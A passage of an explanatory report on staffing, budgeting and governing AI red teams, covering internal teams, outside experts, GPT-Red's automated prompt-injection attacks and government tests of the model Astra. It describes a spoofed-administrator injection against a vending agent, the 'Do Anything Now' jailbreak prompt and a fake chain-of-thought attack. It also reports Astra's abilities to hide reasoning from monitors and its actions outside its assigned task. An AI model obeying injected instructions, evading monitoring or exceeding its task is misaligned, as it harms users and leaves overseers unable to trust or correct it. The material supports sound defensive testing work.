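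The results are weaker evidence about people, because language models are known to be sensitive to the wording of a prompt and human testers may react differently. The figures for examples and definitions are also less secure than those for detail, because both features came with the five original texts, and something else in those texts could explain the difference. A success rate also measures how often attacks work, not how many different harms a team finds. The researchers' conclusion that coverage is mostly a design decision therefore goes somewhat beyond their numbers, although people told to look for one harm will probably report few others.

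Even so, an organiser can easily act on the study by giving each group a brief that names the particular harm it should test for, including a worked example, and setting aside some hours with no assigned target. Feffer and colleagues also want developers to disclose, or at least describe, the instructions they give testers, because readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers had to do.

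### A worked example: a bank's refund agent

Suppose a bank has 400 tester-hours, equivalent to ten people for a 40-hour week, to test an AI customer-service agent that reads customers' messages and can issue refunds. The split below is one reasonable way to divide those hours, not an industry standard.

| Harm | Who suffers | Who or what causes it | Testers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys hidden instructions and leaks data or pays out money | The bank and other customers | An outside attacker | Security testers | 160 |
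| The agent believes a false claim and refunds it | The bank | A dishonest customer or an organised group | Fraud specialists | 80 |
| The agent makes mistakes or drops its safeguards in another language | Customers who use that language, or the bank | The agent's own error, or an attacker who switches language | Native speakers of two customer languages | 80 |
| The agent misses signs that a customer is confused, distressed or under pressure | That customer | The agent's own error, or someone exploiting the customer | Experts on vulnerable customers | 40 |
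| A repair fails or reopens an old flaw | Anyone listed above | A change to the system | Whoever found the flaw | 40 |

Security testers get the largest share because an attacker can automate a successful attack and repeat it many times before the bank notices. They also have the most to test. Their 160 hours allow one person to spend a week on each of four routes: hidden instructions in messages and attachments, access to other customers' records, the limits on refunds, and the conventional software around the agent.

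Fraud specialists get 80 hours because a thief may not need any technical trick. If a customer tells a plausible lie, the agent can work as the bank intended and still lose money. The specialists spend half their hours on fraud by individual claimants and half on organised groups that spread small claims over many accounts. They need less time than the security testers because they work only through the conversation, and because the bank's existing payment checks should catch some of what the agent misses.

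The native speakers get 40 hours for each language. If it takes 15 minutes to hold, judge and record a conversation, that is enough for 160 conversations. A failure that occurs in 2 percent of conversations would then have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.98^160) of appearing at least once. With only 20 hours, the chance falls to about 80 percent. If the failure occurs in 2 percent of refund disputes and nowhere else, and a quarter of the conversations are about refunds, even 40 hours give only about a 55 percent chance of seeing it. The speakers should therefore concentrate on refunds and retry attacks that failed in the bank's main language.

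Experts on vulnerable customers, such as debt advisers or social workers, get 40 hours because their main task is to write realistic cases and judge the replies. They could spend ten hours writing 20 cases, for example a bereaved customer or one whose relative is dictating the messages. The other 30 hours would let them run each case three times, at half an hour a run. This is the weakest part of the plan, because three runs have about an 86 percent chance of missing a failure that happens one time in twenty. The experts will therefore mostly find mistakes that the agent makes often.

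The last 40 hours are for following up on 20 serious findings, at two hours each. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI in real use, suggests periodic rounds of red teaming to see whether updates have created new vulnerabilities or weakened earlier fixes. The bank should reserve this time at the start, or the testers will be tempted to spend it looking for new flaws.

If the bank gave security testers all 400 hours instead of 160, they might find a rare combination of weaknesses that they would otherwise miss. But they would probably overlook lies that break no technical rule, and if they used a translation program to test in another language, they couldn't judge the tone of the replies. The test would almost entirely leave out confused or bereaved customers, because those cases involve no attacker. With no time reserved for follow-up, the bank would have a longer list of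 flaws and no evidence that its repairs had worked.

The right split also depends on what the agent can do. If an employee had to approve every refund, hidden instructions could do less damage, and the bank could move perhaps 40 of the security hours to the experts on vulnerable customers. If the agent could also change a customer's address or send money to a new account, the security testers would need more than 160 hours.

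## Building an internal team

A developer that releases models and products all year has more reason to keep a permanent team than the bank in this example, which tests one product and could hire most of its testers for a week. Google and Microsoft have both publicly described their teams, including who works on them and what happens to the flaws they find.

### How Google and Microsoft organise their teams

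Google has a dedicated AI Red Team alongside its traditional security red team. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explain in *How Google Does It* that each exercise begins with a profile of an imagined attacker. The team draws on Google's threat-intelligence staff and on research from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. It also uses the work of a separate Trust and Safety group that tests for abusive content, so at least some of Google's safety testing happens outside the AI Red Team.

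The AI and traditional teams work together on attacks that need both sets of skills. For example, an attacker who wanted to corrupt a model's training data might first have to break into an internal system and then reach the machines that prepare the data. The traditional team can gain that access, and the AI specialists can then tamper with the data. Fabian and Rosenblatt give no headcount, but they consider an attacker's mindset the most important asset and point out that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics.

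Microsoft puts security and safety testing in one team. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded its AI Red Team in 2018 with cybersecurity experts. Around the same time, Forough Poursabzi led Microsoft researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm people, with or without an attacker. The two groups combined and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, published on Microsoft's news site.

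In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar writes that the team's members speak 17 languages fluently between them, including Flemish and Telugu, and that 95 percent speak more than one. Their fields include bioweapons and social psychology. The team includes people with Ivy League degrees, people who never finished college, military veterans and people who have been in prison. Siva Kumar doesn't explain why they were in prison, but a criminal past evidently doesn't rule out a candidate, whereas IBM's team in 1998 had hired no "reformed" hackers.

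Microsoft's published staff numbers cover a much wider group than its red team. *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (The Star, 2024) reported how the whole workforce responsible for keeping the company's AI products safe grew in 2023. More than half of these people did this work full-time. The red team's workload is more informative. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the team carried out 67 operations in 2024, or more than one a week. These covered the company's Copilot assistants, every major model added to its service for selling access to OpenAI's models, and each new release of Phi, Microsoft's own family of small models.

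Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that her staff work with product developers before anything reaches users. She compared the team to a car's indicator light, which warns of a problem without fully diagnosing it or repairing it. A separate measurement team judges how serious each finding is, and product or platform-security engineers then fix it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a central oversight process to verify before release that staff have dealt with the risks.

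This division of labour lets red teamers spend their time looking for new flaws. Because each finding then passes through several people, someone has to make sure it isn't forgotten.

Microsoft's AI Red Team and its conventional cyber red team are still separate organisations, but according to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), they work together more and more closely because AI agents combine the weaknesses of ordinary software with those of models. Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, expects the distinction to disappear eventually. A company starting now that mainly builds agents could reasonably begin with one combined team.

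### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

In January 2025 Microsoft's team published a report on its tests of more than 100 generative AI products. It sets out eight lessons, with case studies and a scheme for describing threats. Siva Kumar discussed some of the findings in SC Media, including several relevant to hiring.

Researchers have developed programs that generate strings of characters which, added to a forbidden request, make a model comply. When the team searched forums on Reddit, Discord and elsewhere, it found none of these strings in circulation. People were sharing simple prompts in ordinary language, such as "Do Anything Now", which tells a model to play an AI without rules. A team made up only of machine-learning researchers might therefore spend its time on elegant attacks that hardly anyone outside a laboratory uses. Siva Kumar's staff also play a user with no technical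 skill and plenty of time, whom they call a "teenager with a potty mouth".

Conventional security skills also remained useful. The team found that a jailbreak could produce offensive text but could also, for instance, make an AI system delete tables from a database. A tester has to understand both the database and the model to recognise that risk.

The report also describes users who turn to an AI assistant in distress, for example after the death of a pet. A badly tested system could worsen their distress or give them poor medical advice. Siva Kumar wants people with experience simulating such users to run these tests, and he considers psychologists and social scientists critical to the work. He admits the industry handles familiar security failures better than psychological harm.

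### What employees can do that outsiders usually cannot

Employees can test a model while it is still changing. If they find a flaw early, engineers may be able to retrain the model or redesign the product around it. An outsider who gets access a week before launch may find the same flaw too late for any practical fix except an extra filter.

Internal testers can also see how the company works. Google's team simulates attacks that poison training data, plant a hidden trigger in a model or extract the data it learned from. To plan these attacks realistically, testers need to know where the data comes from, who can change it and which systems protect it. Companies treat much of this as a trade secret. Employees already have a duty to keep such secrets, but for each outside tester the company needs a new agreement and must decide how much to reveal.

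Google gives its red team wide freedom to attack live systems, under strict rules. The team may attack only systems, services and devices that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and it must never touch real customer data, so it creates artificial accounts to attack. Members keep a detailed log of everything they do, which protects them if someone questions their actions and helps the defenders tell an exercise from a real intrusion. Afterwards both sides use the log to check which attacks the defenders noticed, a comparison that an outsider who sees only a model's replies can't make.

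Employees are also still there after a repair, so they can repeat the original attack, try variations and run the same test on the next version. IT Brief UK reported that Microsoft has built a tool called RAMPART that turns a red team's findings into repeatable tests. Testers can ask engineers why they fixed a problem in a particular way, and engineers can ask testers to attack a repair before it is finished. Westerhoff said that her team regularly learns from the people who measure and fix its findings.

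A tester can do all of this without being on the developer's staff. METR's employee got deep access during his three weeks inside Anthropic, but a permanent team doesn't have to negotiate for access each time a model changes.

### What employees may miss or leave unsaid

Members of an internal red team depend on the company whose product they criticise. A serious finding can delay a launch that their colleagues have worked on for months, and the people it annoys may influence the red team's pay or promotions. Members who own shares in the company also have a direct interest in the product's success, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a rule that would bar them from leading an audit of the company.

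Internal red teamers also have little freedom to refuse a test. A manager can choose which product they test, how long they have and when they must stop. An outside firm loses the fee if it turns down a contract whose terms would make the test meaningless, but an employee who refuses may lose their job. The non-disclosure agreements and corporate norms that Gillespie and colleagues described also make it hard for employees to raise concerns publicly. Google's red team writes up its exercises as "attack narratives" for the relevant staff, so Google decides what outsiders learn from them.

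Shared blind spots are harder to deal with because the team can't see them. Even a team that speaks 17 languages works for one employer, with the same tools and the same rules about harmful content. Microsoft concedes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that many of the most dangerous failures require expertise "that no single internal team can fully replicate on its own", and it has formed an alliance with universities to supply some of it.

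Experience can also create blind spots. Siva Kumar's team had spent years attacking older machine-learning systems when it received GPT-4, before ChatGPT's public release. Its tools, catalogue of failures and procedures all stopped working, but early access gave the team time to start again. The episode also shows that people who have refined their methods together can all be unprepared for the same change, which is a good reason to hire regularly from outside the team's circle.

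### Who should be able to stop a release

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argues that conflicting interests may prevent an internal team from ever recommending that a company block a release. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it, but they often have no power to enforce that recommendation.

The paper examines six exercises. Five each tested one developer's system: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was the public event at DEF CON. All six found problematic or risky behaviour, but none led a developer to decide against releasing the model. Developers instead proposed or made fixes, often without giving enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the fixes were sufficient.

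The cases fit the argument but don't prove it. Some of the repairs may have been good enough to justify a release. The researchers also found their cases by searching public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly abandons a model after internal tests has little reason to publicize those tests. Their reasoning about incentives is more convincing than the six cases, because even an honest tester who expects management to reject a recommendation may stop making it.

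Having the red team report to a security or risk executive instead of the head of the product would help a little, because its manager would have no launch date to meet and could more easily deliver bad news. Microsoft keeps its AI Red Team separate from the people who build the technology, and Westerhoff's work informs the company's most senior executives. But those executives also want successful products, and neither Westerhoff nor Siva Kumar claims that the team can stop a release.

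Giving the red team a veto would solve that problem but create others. Red teams find flaws in almost every model, so a veto over any flaw would block almost every release. The team would have to decide which flaws were serious enough to justify a veto, although its job is to find failures, not to measure how often they occur. Colleagues would also have a strong reason to press testers to describe findings as minor.

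An automatic hold would probably work better. Before testing starts, the company would define which findings are too serious for a release. Any such finding, from an employee or an outsider, would stop the launch until the testers had repeated the attack and confirmed that the fix worked. An executive outside the product division could override the hold, but only in writing and under their own name, with copies to the board and the outside testers. Employees would then only have to report what they found, without having to block the launch themselves, and outsiders would gain some of the power they lack.

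The company could still set the threshold too high, or argue that a finding falls below it. Feffer and colleagues suggest combining internal and external testers, but only if there is a way to disclose what the testers recommended and what the developer did about it. That disclosure matters most when an executive has overruled a hold. The red team's bonuses should not depend on launch dates, and its head should be able to go to the board without a manager's permission.

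### GPT-Red and the jobs left for people

Skilled testers are scarce, and companies have long used software to help each one do more. Microsoft's free toolkit PyRIT helps testers automate attacks on generative AI. Siva Kumar still relies on people to judge specialised content, notice bias and decide whether a reply would make someone uncomfortable.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much more ambitious tool, GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives two reasons for building it: exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run, and they produce too few varied attacks to train a model to resist them.

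In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the training, which they call self-play. They started with GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and had it practise against several "defender" models that were learning at the same time. In each round, a defender gets an ordinary task, such as searching the web or reading email, and GPT-Red gets a harmful goal, such as making the defender leak private data. GPT-Red can alter either one item the defender will read, such as a search result, or a small set of files. It tries drafts of the change on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final version.

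GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack obeys the rules and works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often kept using one narrow type of attack, so the researchers added more defenders with different weaknesses. Training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

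OpenAI's main comparison of GPT-Red with human testers used scenarios from a prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of them and the human testers in 13 percent. Part of this lead comes from practice against the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without trying it out, and much better once it could test its drafts. The contest also fixed the goals and the places where an attack could go, so it measured skill at writing attacks, not at choosing what to attack. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not universally better than human testers, who may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses.

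The researchers also tested GPT-Red against a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the agent a message with false data that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

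OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, with results that vary by type of attack. GPT-5.6 fails against 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, OpenAI's term for messages in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against it is below 4 percent. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports a success rate of just under 23 percent for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks.

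All these figures are OpenAI's own claims. The company built the attacker, trained the defenders and ran the comparisons, and it does not plan to release GPT-Red. Jessica Ji, an AI security analyst at CSET, told MIT Technology Review that the results "look very promising", but her comment is an opinion, not a replication. OpenAI also presented the "fake chain of thought", an attack that imitates a model's own working notes, as GPT-Red's discovery. A team with no connection to OpenAI then reported that it had devised a very similar attack at around the same time, for a contest OpenAI had organised. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the attack first, but it has updated its paper to acknowledge the other work.

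Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red less on images, multi-message attacks, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. MIT Technology Review reports that it is not good at back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers manage easily. Developers therefore still need testers who can gradually manipulate a model into misbehaving, as a fraudster or a manipulative user might.

Automation also changes the mix of jobs. A company needs fewer people to reword known attacks and more to invent new ones. OpenAI's staff already give GPT-Red an attack that a person devised and ask it for every variation. Engineers have to build realistic practice settings and write rules for scoring success. Someone also has to check the scores. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 on attacks written by people, the automated grader recorded one success that human inspection showed was a mistake. Security staff also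 have to control who can use a model that excels at breaking into other systems.

Few organisations could copy the project. The paper has eighteen authors, and the researchers told MIT Technology Review that they had worked on the model for more than a year. A smaller company can still use free toolkits for repetitive work. The bank with the refund agent, for example, could have software try thousands of hidden instructions overnight and let its security testers spend their 160 hours on the most promising ones. Its fraud specialists and debt advisers would save much less time, because much of their work is inventing believable customers and judging how the agent treats them.

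## Recruiting outside experts, firms and institutes

A developer without a virologist or Farsi speaker on staff can hire one for a few days or bring in an organisation that specialises in testing models. Ahmad and colleagues list individual experts, academic groups and specialist organisations among the outsiders who may join a red team, and government institutes now do similar work. In each case, the developer knows who the testers are before they begin.

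The table compares these four sources. Most entries are general expectations, and a contract can change nearly any of them.

| | Individual experts | Specialist firms and non-profits | University groups | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | Hourly pay, plus staff time to find and manage people | Usually a project fee, often the largest bill | A gift or grant | Usually no fee, but staff time and access to the model |
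| Speed | Weeks to recruit, then a few hours or days each | Fast, if the tests already exist | Slow, because research follows its own timetable | Depends on how early the developer grants access |
| Skill | Deep knowledge of one field, language or region | Practised attackers with ready-made tests | New methods and neglected subjects | Knowledge of national security threats |
| Independence | Limited, because the developer decides whom to invite again | Limited, with more money at stake | High if the money has no conditions | No fee to protect, but access may need the developer's consent |
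| Right to publish | Little about the test itself | Whatever the contract allows | Usually full for the group's own research | Often broad, except for sensitive details |

### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training and about seven months before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 experts took part. They came mainly from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare, and OpenAI chose them for their research or experience in areas it considered risky. They tested early versions with few safeguards, then versions with safeguards still in development, and OpenAI used their findings to decide what to test next.

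For *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), the Financial Times interviewed more than a dozen of the experts who tested OpenAI's model. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, 50 people would have cost between $50,000 and $200,000 in fees. This estimate excludes the pay of the employees who find the experts and interpret their reports. In OpenAI's job notice *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, for example, this work includes identifying outside experts, assessing the quality of red-team reports and turning the findings into recommendations.

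Several of the experts found problems that an ordinary employee would probably have missed. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, asked the model questions in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, got prejudiced answers when he asked about particular groups of people.

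OpenAI used the findings to retrain the model. Murgia reports that security testers saw its answers become much safer during the exercise, and that many of the experts thought OpenAI had been rigorous. But Pakzad still found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities in later versions.

Gollo was the only African tester. OpenAI acknowledged that its selection favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, and that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably affected how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also expected that its recruitment method would favour the risks that academics and AI companies already worry about. Any developer that recruits through its staff's professional contacts should expect the same bias.

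### The Red Teaming Network

In 2023 OpenAI tried to widen its choice of red teamers with an open call for a standing group, the Red Teaming Network. Anyone could apply until 1 December that year. The company wanted people it could call on at several stages of a model's development, without starting a new search before each big launch.

OpenAI looked for proven expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. The fields it named included chemistry, finance, child safety and anthropology. Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with language models. OpenAI gave priority to geographic variety and to usually underrepresented groups.

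Members of OpenAI's red-teaming network choose how much time to give, and OpenAI considered even five hours a year useful. It pays them for the projects they join but does not promise to invite them to every one. Their work for the network falls under a non-disclosure agreement, and some of it may stay confidential indefinitely. Members can publish their own research, but this does not give them the right to publish what they find in a test, so OpenAI decides which findings the public sees. It has published many of them in blog posts and in system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models.

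A "no conflicts of interest" condition is hard to apply to experts in a young industry. Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers often have research or business interests, and that early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage over competitors. One GPT-4 tester, for example, had co-founded a company that makes an AI video editor. Early access could have been useful to someone in that position, whether or not they took advantage of it. A developer that excluded everyone with such interests would lose many of the people who know the subject, but it can ask candidates to declare their interests and keep them away from tests where those interests matter.

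### From lists of people to lists of organisations

OpenAI had more than 100 outside red teamers test GPT-4o in 2024, according to its *GPT-4o System Card*. In the last phase, 65 of them used near-final versions through the iPhone app's voice mode, much as a customer would.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a recent flagship model, puts more weight on organisations. It describes tests by the security companies Gray Swan and Irregular, the non-profit SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). These names can't be compared with the earlier headcounts, because an organisation might assign two people to a model or twenty. To judge the effort, a reader needs to know how many people worked on each test, for how long and on which version. The phrase "internal and external red-teaming" in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* doesn't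 provide these details by itself.

### What specialist organisations offer

A specialist organisation can reuse a test it has already built. SecureBio supplied OpenAI with 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology, written and reviewed by virologists. Each question describes a scenario and lists several statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no false ones. When SecureBio gave the test to 36 expert virologists, they averaged 22.1 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent. OpenAI can give each new model the same test within days, whereas newly recruited experts would first have to write the questions and agree on the answers.

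SecureBio also examined Astra itself, including a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. Its experts' judgement mattered even on scored tests. On one test, Astra gave the first full-mark answer SecureBio had seen, but expert reviewers doubted that the answer would work reliably in practice.

Irregular tested whether Astra could attack real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's largest set, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 34. One flaw Astra exploited let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. Few individual experts have the equipment to run hundreds of such attacks safely.

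Gray Swan, which also runs public attack contests, tested resistance to prompt injection with 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful because both models faced the same attacks, but an attacker who invents a new method may succeed more often than these estimates.

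Ready-made tests also become less useful over time. Models may learn the answers from published material, or become so good that the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its own biology tests for the second reason. A developer that hires a firm should therefore ask how old its tests are and also pay for some new attacks.

The bank with the refund agent could sensibly hire a security firm for the 160 hours of technical testing, because it needs several kinds of attacker for one week. It could hire its native speakers and debt advisers individually. A firm might find those people too, but it would charge the bank for recruiting them.

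### Microsoft's alliance with universities

On 27 July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). As part of it, the company's AI Red Team has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. EXTRA also includes a network of specialists who will take part in red teaming where Microsoft's own staff lack knowledge of a language, a culture or a type of attack. The network resembles OpenAI's, but the announcement gives no pay or publication terms.

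Two universities have disclosed that they received $25,000 each. The University of Washington's gift went to the laboratory of Emily Tseng, who studies how people misuse technology in their relationships and daily lives, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). New York University's gift went to its Alignment Research Group, which studies the longer-term dangers of very capable AI (NYU, 2026). If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000. At the $100 an hour that GPT-4's testers earned, $25,000 would buy 250 hours of work, but in a university it might cover only part of a doctoral student's costs for a year.

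An unrestricted gift comes without a task. Microsoft says it does not want to steer the research toward product requirements or "predefined deliverables". Its terms for a different research grant, in the *Security, Privacy & Cryptography research area*, show what "unrestricted" can mean. The winners decide how to spend the money, their results are meant to be public, and Microsoft gives them no data that isn't already public.

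This freedom makes the laboratories more independent than a hired tester but less useful for a particular launch, because a group that owes Microsoft no report can't be relied on to test next month's product. Some of the laboratories study how AI can help defenders, which is valuable but isn't red teaming. Nicolas Papernot, a professor at the University of Toronto, said in the announcement that partnerships give researchers access to frontier technology, but the announcement doesn't promise the laboratories access to any unreleased model.

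An unrestricted gift doesn't remove every tie, either. Tseng came to Washington from a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she had contributed to the company's work on AI safety. Microsoft may have learned there that she was good, and the fellowship isn't evidence of bias. But the company chose the recipients and can decide whether to give again. When Microsoft mentions the alliance as a sign of outside scrutiny, it makes sense to ask whether a laboratory has tested a Microsoft product and published the result.

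### What government institutes offer

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows what a government institute can do in a short time. The institute studied whether overseers could still detect misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. AISI found that, without writing any notes, Astra had a 50 percent success rate on mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same rate only on problems that take a person under 4 minutes. When told to write its notes in a particular way, Astra complied in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing.

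The institute described several limits of these results, which OpenAI published in its own system card. AISI had not tested whether Astra actually evades its monitors. It had run out of time for tests in which the model works through a task with tools, and it thought the mathematics score might be too high if Astra's training had included similar problems. AISI also reported incomplete access, with up to 80 percent of the summaries of the model's reasoning missing in some long tests. According to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found in separate work that Astra would still take actions outside its assigned task.

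In the United States, the main partner for developers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes an agreement with the center to improve adversarial tests, with shared datasets and repeatable procedures. Such an agreement gives a developer better testing methods as well as a second opinion on its model.

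In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing the most advanced American models before release to see whether they can carry out cyberattacks. The framework follows from the June 2026 order on early government access. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies can choose whether to take part. Developers that do are assessed by people who know what hostile states can already do, but a company that expects a bad result can decline.

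Government institutes also have limited staff and a mandate centred on severe risks, so the bank could not expect one to test its refund agent. It might, however, use a method that an institute has published.

### The problem of repeat business

A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to please the developer that pays it. Suppose it charges $200,000 to test each new model and has a 90 percent chance of winning the next contract after every job. If the developer never rehires a firm it has dropped, the firm can expect nine more jobs (0.9 ÷ 0.1), worth $1.8 million. If an honest but harsh report lowers that chance to 70 percent from then on, the firm can expect only 2.3 more jobs (0.7 ÷ 0.3), worth about $470,000. The report would cost it about $1.3 million in expected fees, more than six times what it was paid to write it.

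The figures are invented, but they show why the pressure can be strong even when nobody asks for a favour. The firm can give in to it without lying, by accepting a narrow scope or an unreasonable deadline, spending less time on the subjects most likely to embarrass the client, or calling a serious flaw "moderate".

But a testing firm's business depends on its credibility, and a firm that approves a model just before strangers break it will find it harder to win other clients. This deterrent works only if outsiders can see what the firm concluded, so the right to publish is very important.

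Irregular published an unfavourable conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), judging that attackers' use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". This counts in the firm's favour, but it is weak evidence of independence because OpenAI had already placed Astra at the highest level of its own scale for cyber risk. Irregular's findings were, if anything, milder than OpenAI's. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's own experts reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Stronger evidence would be a firm publicly contradicting a client that had declared its model safe.

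Individuals face the same incentive on a smaller scale, because OpenAI decides which network members to invite to each project. Government institutes have no fee to lose, but where testing is voluntary they still need the developer's consent to get access to its next model.

The most direct remedy is to take the choice of tester away from the developer. Both proposals mentioned earlier, pooled funding and having regulators assign auditors in rotation, would do this. The firm in the example could then write a harsh report without reducing its chance of further work. The drawbacks of rotation are that few organisations can test for biological weapons or unknown software flaws, and that each new one would need time to learn how the developer's systems work.

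A developer can reduce the problem without waiting for a regulator. It could sign a two- or three-year contract that pays the same whatever the firm finds, and let someone outside the product division decide on renewal. It could also agree at the start that the firm may publish its conclusions after a fixed delay for repairs. These terms would not make the firm fully independent, but they would let it report flaws without the threat of losing next month's work.

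### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed, among other things, that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported.

An embedded evaluator, like METR's tester at Anthropic, can examine a company's internal systems. They might also start well before a launch, avoiding the time shortage that limited AISI's work on Astra.

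Embedding evaluators in a company doesn't solve the problem of repeat business, and could make it worse. An organisation with people inside a company has more to lose if the company removes them, and evaluators who work alongside the engineers every day may start to see the product as they do. The pledges are also voluntary. Their value will depend on terms such as who selects the evaluators, who pays them, what they may publish, and whether the company must disclose an early end to the arrangement.

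### How an audit differs from a red team

Illinois will go further than a pledge by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Unlike a red team, which can follow any promising lead, an auditor compares what a company does with fixed criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the company's own published safety rules, and gives a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that gives useful help with a biological weapon. The red team tries to get that help from the model. The auditor checks whether the red team had suitable experts and enough time, whether managers saw its findings, and whether the company held the model back when it should have. The auditor might repeat some attacks or commission new ones, but could do much of the work by reading records and interviewing staff. OpenAI describes its Red Teaming Network as a complement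 to third-party audits. Ahmad and colleagues add that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company, and a way to hold the company accountable for the risks testers find.

The two jobs therefore call for different people, since a skilled jailbreaker may not know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, and an experienced auditor may never have got past a model's refusal. Giving one firm both jobs for the same model is also unwise, because its auditors would have to judge their own colleagues' testing.

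A legal requirement creates steady demand for auditors, which should make each less dependent on any one client. But if developers can choose and pay their own auditors, a firm that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

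## Running contests and bug bounties

Anyone who meets the entry conditions can take part in a contest or bug bounty, so the developer doesn't choose its testers. It pays them for results rather than hours. A contest has fixed dates and usually ranks its entrants, whereas a bounty stays open. In conventional security, someone who earns a bounty also gets credit in the software maker's advisory, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

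Contests open to anyone can attract people recruiters would not have looked for. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform, the Arena, was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models.

### From entry rules to repairs

The organiser first decides who may enter. Gray Swan admits only adults to the Arena, allows one account each and excludes people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. Its employees, current contractors and internal testers can't win prizes. At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, the Zero Day Initiative also excludes people who live with the sponsor's employees. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is stricter and only admits testers who have been accepted through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for others. They then get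 free access to a model to test.

Organizers also set rules of conduct. For a contest in spring 2025, Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* banned automated tools and told entrants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the end. Entrants could also be disqualified for trying to identify the models, whose names Gray Swan had hidden. The ban on automation keeps the contest a test of human skill, the secrecy gives developers some time to fix the flaws, and the hidden names make it harder to single out one company. Kahn reports that in tests of AI agents, a person must stay in control of each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

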